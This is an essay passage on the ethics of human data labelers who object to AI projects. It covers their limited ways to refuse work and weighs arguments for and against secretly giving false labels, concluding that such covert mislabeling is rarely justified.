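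The Data Labelers Association in Kenya has a voluntary code of conduct for employers, which accompanies a model contract, according to the program entry for the conference talk *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up* (Kinyua, 2025). While drafting the code, the association told WageIndicator that the aims included sick leave and maternity leave. These benefits could make refusal less risky even without a rule about refusing, since workers with secure contracts have less to fear from a dispute.

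Outside pressure can also change a company's practices. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, gave Appen 4 out of 10. Appen made 15 changes after working with Fairwork, including a standard process for seeking workers' consent and a better appeals system. The consent process is meant to help workers understand risks to themselves, but Appen could also use it to explain who the client is and what the data are for.

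Some countries legally protect employees who refuse certain work on grounds of conscience, but many labelers are contractors. Contractors can usually turn down a task, but a platform may then offer them less work. *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, by Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, traces many of data workers' problems partly to their status as contractors. The report assessed a draft international convention on platform work before a vote planned for June 2026, and recommended better protection for data workers.

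People who take part in research have a clearer right to leave. In a case study of DeepMind, Partnership on AI explains that participants in studies overseen by an ethics board must be free to opt in and out, and that their pay can't depend on completing a task successfully. Most commercial labeling falls outside such rules, and university projects often don't have to follow the strictest ones. All the academic designers Qian and colleagues interviewed said their ethics boards had classed their work as exempt.

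### The case for covert mislabeling

When labelers have no safe way to refuse, some may consider false labels a legitimate form of resistance. For example, a labeler working on video footage might discover that their labels will help police track peaceful protesters. They could lose their account if they complain, and if they quit, somebody else will label the footage. Talking to a journalist could break a non-disclosure agreement. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) reports that such agreements routinely stop data workers from reporting harms.

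Defenders of covert mislabeling could argue that the labeler owes the requester little honesty. If the requester hid the system's purpose, the labeler never agreed to help with surveillance. Many people would also excuse a clerk who secretly misfiled records to protect families from persecution. If that deception is acceptable, secretly mislabeling training data seems acceptable in some cases too.

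Workers also have reason to doubt that an employer would treat an objection fairly. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* reports testimony that moderators could lose money for missing performance targets even when the content was unclear. Workers who can lose pay over an honest judgment may not believe an employer who promises that they can object safely.

### The case against it

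Labelers who secretly give wrong labels deceive both the requester and the people who use the finished system, who may have had no part in hiding its purpose. If labelers weaken a hate speech filter this way, the targets of hate speech will see more abuse. False labels can also hurt coworkers. When two objectors outvote an honest labeler, a check based on agreement counts the honest answer as the mistake, and the honest labeler may lose pay.

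Labelers can also be wrong about the purpose. Someone who left tire tracks unmarked in Kauffman's border images to protect refugees from capture could have hidden those refugees from rescuers. Secrecy about the purpose makes it harder for labelers to object openly and to know whether false labels would do more good than harm.

Covert mislabeling hides the objection from people who could act on it. A manager who sees only errors will probably order more training or stricter checks, and has no reason to reconsider the project. Journalists and regulators don't learn of the objection either. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association points to "name and shame" campaigns as one way workers are already protesting publicly. A defender of covert mislabeling could reply that such campaigns need people who can risk being identified, or an organization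 willing to speak for them.

Another objection is that people on any side could use the same tactic. If opponents of surveillance may mislabel footage, people who want more racist abuse online could claim the same right to mislabel posts. Defenders can answer that only a good cause justifies deception, but both groups believe their cause is good, and nobody can challenge them because they act in secret. Both groups could also refuse openly, which would leave the final decision open to argument.

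One person's false labels also usually have little effect on a large system, so someone acting alone takes a risk and acts dishonestly for very little gain. A group large enough to affect the system might have enough members to refuse openly, as the DataWorks staff did. This argument is weaker where the requester can easily replace everyone who refuses, because false labels remain in the data after the workers have gone.

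Covert mislabeling is therefore easiest to defend when the labeler has good evidence of serious harm, open refusal is dangerous, and few other people depend on accurate labels. These conditions probably rarely occur together. Skipping items or quitting avoids giving false answers, although it may achieve less. Quiet leniency is a milder case, since it involves no false answer when the guideline doesn't settle how to label a post.

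A requester can repair false labels without deciding whether the labeler was justified. The labeler is often the only person who knows which labels are false, so it may be worth promising not to punish anyone who comes forward before the data are used. Some people might take advantage of the promise, but without it the requester may have to relabel everything that person labeled.
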